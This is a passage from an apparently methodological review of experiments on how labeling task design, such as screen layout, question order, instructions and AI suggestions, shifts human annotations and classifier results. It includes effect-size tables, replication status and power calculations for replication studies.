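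The response format could also explain much of the gap. Workers in the factual condition answered three separate questions, and one careless yes was enough for a violation. If they carelessly answered yes to each question 5% of the time, 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of harmless items would count as violations. Workers in the rule condition instead selected features from a list, so the two formats differ in the same way as condition A and the other screens in the 2023 tweet experiment. This difference could explain why 11 of the 12 features were more common in the factual condition. Workers in a further condition were told what the judgments were for, such as deciding whether meals were healthy, but they still answered separate questions, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

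The researchers also trained classifiers on both kinds of label and tested them on labels from the rule condition. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and flagged too many items. For comments, switching to rule labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. According to the paper, factual labels reduced accuracy on average by as much as removing 50% to 95% of the training data would. That comparison depends on how much accuracy improves with more training data. If accuracy barely rises after the first few hundred items, removing half of 2,000 items lowers it only slightly.

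In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues had 156 professional annotators and 708 Mechanical Turk workers outline surgical instruments in video frames from keyhole operations. Some read minimal text instructions, others longer text, and others longer text with pictures. Longer text alone had no detectable effect. With longer text and pictures, the odds of a severe error, such as missing an instrument completely, were 0.37 times the odds with minimal text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50).

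The pictures may not explain all of the improvement. The illustrated instructions were also longer, with 961 words compared with 446 in the longer text-only version and 168 in the minimal one. Rädsch and colleagues also tested the three versions one after another, at least ten days apart, instead of assigning them at random. But severe errors fell at all five labor providers with the illustrated instructions, so a change at a single company can't explain the result.

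### The effects on a common scale

A gap of five percentage points means more between 2% and 7% than between 50% and 55%. Two other measures take this into account. The odds ratio divides the odds of a label in one condition by the odds in the other. Cohen's h is the difference between two shares after a transformation:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

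In the 2023 tweet experiment, annotators labeled 58.8% of tweets offensive in condition B (two screens) and 51.6% in condition A (one screen), a gap of 7.2 percentage points. The odds ratio is 1.34, and Cohen's h is 0.14.

The table uses the same conversion wherever the published figures allow it. Each odds ratio (OR) is the larger odds divided by the smaller. Annotator and label counts cover the whole experiment, not only the two conditions compared.

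| Study | Manipulation and task | Annotators | Labels | Effect on labels | Effect on a model | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* | Hate speech question first instead of second; tweets | 1,007 | 20,140 | 7.3 points (OR 1.35, h 0.15) | Not tested | Yes |
| Eckman and colleagues, same experiment | Less hateful tweets first instead of more hateful ones | 1,007 | 20,140 | 18 points (OR 2.11, h 0.37) | Not tested | Unclear |
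| Kern and colleagues | Two screens instead of one; tweets | 917 | 44,900 of each kind | 7.2 points (OR 1.34, h 0.14) | 2.0 points of balanced accuracy | Yes |
| Item-order study, same labels | Fiftieth tweet instead of first | 917 | 44,900 of each kind | 4.5 points (OR 1.20, h 0.09) | Not tested | No |
| Mathur and colleagues | Same previous label instead of opposite; order of events | 10 per item | 10 per item | 14 points (OR 1.77, h 0.28) | Not tested | No |
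| Sap and colleagues | Author's likely race shown; tweets in African American English | 191 | About 13,500, including other tweets | 12.4 points (OR 1.72, h 0.26) | Not tested | Unclear |
| Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues | Strictest definition of an argument instead of three others | 1,013 | About 9,600 | 6 to 14 points in the pilot (h 0.12 to 0.29) | About 11 points of F1 from changing the test labels | Yes |
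| Wessel and colleagues | Two definitions of linguistic bias; news | 354 | About 8,500 | 0.80 on a six-point scale | Not tested | Yes |
| Rädsch and colleagues | Pictures and more text in instructions; surgical images | 864 | 14,040 annotated images | OR 2.70 for severe errors | Not tested | No |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Factual questions instead of a rule; images and comments | 20 per item and condition | 320,000 | Up to 20 points | 5.5% in accuracy for comments | Unclear |
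| Beck and colleagues | Typing a correction required; emission figures | 2,784 | 19,488 | 2 points of accuracy (OR 1.09, h 0.04) | Not tested | Yes |
| Schroeder and colleagues | AI suggestions shown; interview quotes | 410 | 5 per quote and condition | 41 to 47 points more agreement with the AI (h 0.87 to 1.03) | 32 points of F1 from changing the test labels | Unclear |
| Bansal and colleagues | Choices instead of ratings; chatbot responses | 26 | 6,000 | Formats disagree on 59.4% of pairs | 5.9 points of win rate, using AI feedback | Unclear |
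| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | "Immediate outcomes" instead of "prefer"; driving game | 18 | 871 | 10.4 points (OR 1.55, h 0.21) | Better rewards, without a formal test | Yes |

The effects of screen layout and question order are small by Cohen's convention, but they can still matter. In a million labels, a 7.2-percentage-point shift changes the number of offensive labels by 72,000. Showing annotators a suggested label has by far the largest effect, but that effect is on agreement with the AI model, not on how common a label is.

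The effects in the model column are much harder to compare. Only two rows, from Kern and colleagues and from Balagopalan and colleagues, give results for classifiers trained on human labels from different instruments. In two other rows, only the labels used to score a model differed.

### Fewer datasets than papers

The papers on screen layout draw on only two datasets, so counting papers overstates the evidence. The classifier comparison, the item-order study, the simulation with invented annotator populations and the human benchmark of Reiter and colleagues all use the same set of human labels. The 2022 experiment adds a second set, from the same research group and the same collection of tweets. Only the first set has been used to test classifiers.

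The broader claim that task design affects classifiers has more support. Balagopalan and colleagues provide evidence from four datasets, and the 2023 study of links between pieces of text adds evidence from another, though neither study compares screen layouts.

Label shares vary across the five human screens partly because each screen had different annotators. If labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05, the difference in annotators alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage points for offensive language and 0.9 for hate speech. The observed standard deviations are 3.3 and 2.7, so most of the variation has another source.

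Reiter and colleagues also report that showing both questions together lowered people's offensive labels by 6.0 points but raised AI models' by 2.7. However, the 2.7 figure comes from prompts that asked about offensive language first, while the human screen listed hate speech first. With hate speech first, the models' increase was 1.1 points, and it was not significant once the analysis let the effect differ between models. The prompts also required an answer to both questions, whereas people could leave a box unticked. The AI results therefore don't contradict the tick-box effect in people.

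### Replications and null results

A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onward (June 2024 onward for other languages) found no direct replication of the 2023 tweet experiment with new human labels. The search didn't cover replications of the studies on dialect, argument definitions, ratings or preference wording, so some of those may exist. The course that Eckman and colleagues taught in May 2026 still relies on the 2023 experiment for evidence of how design affects classifiers, and it lists no replication. Two of the course's three teachers worked on that experiment.

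The table below counts a finding as directly replicated if researchers repeated the same manipulation with new data, even within one paper.

| Finding | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The strictest definition yields the fewest arguments | Directly replicated | Pilot and main study by one team |
| AI suggestions pull labels toward them | Directly replicated | A second model's suggestions in the same study |
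| Separate questions yield more labels than a tick list | Supported only in another task | Surveys, and possibly the images and comments |
| Earlier items change later labels | Supported only in another task | Reviews, documents and other crowdsourced data, in both directions |
| Annotators avoid answers that create extra work | Supported only in another task | Survey filter questions |
| Comparisons give more consistent results than ratings | Supported only in another task | Words and paintings, but not chatbot responses |
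| Conservative men label more sentences as arguments | Contradicted | The pilot found the reverse, with very small groups |
| Pairwise evaluation favors pairwise-trained reward models | Contradicted, weakly | No such advantage in the data of Wang and colleagues |
| A conditional hate speech question yields more hate labels when it comes first | Untested | The 2023 experiment always asked both questions |
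| "Yes" labels become rarer during a session | Untested | No repeat with a separate order for each annotator |
| Screen layout changes classifier accuracy | Untested | One set of human labels |
| The author's likely race changes offensiveness labels | Untested | One study |
| Pictures in instructions reduce severe errors | Untested | One study, without randomization |
| "Immediate outcomes" changes preferences | Untested | The follow-up used another wording |

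Neither direct replication is independent, because in both cases the same researchers did the repeat.

Two of the experiments with human annotators were preregistered, one on emission figures and one on vaccine quotes. The emission-figures experiment found no clear effect of early errors or of a bonus. Beck cites one earlier study in which performance bonuses improved labels and three others that did not confirm this.

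Balagopalan and colleagues also found no significant difference between asking whether an item complied with a rule and asking whether it violated the rule. This comparison is the closest labeling counterpart to asking survey respondents whether to allow or forbid something. Asking for the judgment before or after the features made no significant difference either. Both checks used only part of the data, so they could have missed small effects.

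There is little evidence from other languages or from experts. The Setswana labeling project didn't vary the design of the labeling task. The study of Chinese paintings compared two response formats with 15 experts as judges, and the surgical study used professional annotators rather than surgeons.

### Weaknesses the studies share

Many of the studies make more comparisons than their main results show. Five screens form ten pairs, so comparing them on two labels takes twenty comparisons. Even if layout had no effect, about one of the twenty would pass the usual 5% threshold. Dividing the threshold by twenty corrects for this, and a gap must then be at least about 3.0 standard errors to pass. With an annotator correlation of 0.05, the 7.2-point gap in offensive labels passes at 5.3 standard errors, but the 2.8-point gap in hate labels between the same two screens is too small, at 2.3 standard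 errors.

Selective publication is harder to assess. Researchers have published several null results, but nobody can count the experiments that went unpublished. The problem is worst for small studies, because only a large estimate can reach significance in them. In the driving game, with nine people per wording and an annotator correlation of 0.1, a gap has to reach about 17 points to be significant. If the true effect were 5 points, every significant result in the right direction would exaggerate it at least threefold. The comparison of ratings with choices was also small, with only 13 people per format.

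Most of the larger text experiments also recruited only people in the United States, but real projects often hire annotators elsewhere. Beck mentions a project in which 48% of the people labeling English tweets for hate speech lived in Venezuela. No one has tested whether layout affects annotators differently when their first language isn't English.

The size of an effect can depend on the workforce. Adding pictures to longer text reduced severe errors by a median of 34% at the four professional companies but by 14% on Mechanical Turk. The workforce mattered more than the pictures, since a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times a crowdworker's.

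### How many annotators a replication needs

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hate labels from 30% to 33%, at the usual two-sided 5% threshold. If all labels were independent, each condition would need

(1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760 labels

With 50 items per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The requirement grows to about 12,970 labels, or 260 annotators per condition.

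The number of annotators needed depends heavily on the correlation, rising from 186 per condition at 0.03 to 444 at 0.1. The assumed 0.05 is somewhat cautious. Differences between annotators accounted for 3% of the variability in the 2022 labels, and Beck and colleagues planned their emissions experiment with a design effect of 1.25, which implies a correlation of about 0.03 if it refers to ten tables per person. Giving each annotator more items helps little, since even with 100 items each the study would still need 224 annotators per condition.

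By the same calculation, the 2023 experiment, with roughly 183 annotators per condition, had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 3.6 points. It would have needed nearly 1,200 per condition to have the same chance of detecting the 1.4-point effect of question order.

A replication also needs many items, because a layout may affect some tweets much more than others. If the effect varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 15 points, this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 3.4 points with 20 tweets and 0.5 points with 1,000.

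A convincing replication would come from a different research group, with new annotators and items and a preregistered main comparison. It should keep the original wording and definitions, since changing them would make a failure hard to interpret. Showing two groups of annotators the same screen would provide the missing baseline for how much labels differ between groups when the design is identical.

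### Why more random seeds are not enough

A large set of labels is not enough for comparing trained models. Kern and colleagues trained ten models per condition, but all ten learned from the same people's labels, so any unusual strictness or carelessness in that group affected every model. Chew and colleagues distinguish stable differences between annotators from temporary lapses such as tiredness. Retraining models on the same labels does not average out either kind of error.

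Suppose a researcher recruits K separate samples of annotators per condition and trains S models on each. The standard error of the condition's average score is then

SE = √(σ²(annotators)/K + σ²(seeds)/(K × S))

If the standard deviations across samples and across seeds are both 1 point, ten seeds on one sample give a standard error of 1.05 points. A thousand seeds would only reduce it to 1.00. Two seeds on each of five samples also require ten models, but give a standard error of 0.55 points.

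The 2023 results allow a rough estimate of how much changing annotators affects accuracy. Conditions B to E each had different annotators, and their average balanced accuracies varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 points for offensive language and 1.0 for hate speech. This variation includes any real differences between the four layouts, so it probably overstates the effect of changing annotators. Condition A scored 2.4 points below the other four on offensive language, about five times the standard error that this variation implies. Because the variation is estimated from only four conditions, the p-value is about 0.02. For hate speech, condition A's score is well within the range expected from this variation.

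If hate speech scores vary by 1 point between annotator samples, detecting a 2-point difference between two layouts with 80% power would take about five samples per layout. If each sample were the size of the original groups, that would be roughly 900 people per layout.

Beck describes research that concluded that the people who create training data shouldn't also create the test data, because a model can learn their habits and score higher for reproducing them. Kern and colleagues split their data by tweet, so many of the same people probably labeled both the training and test sets.
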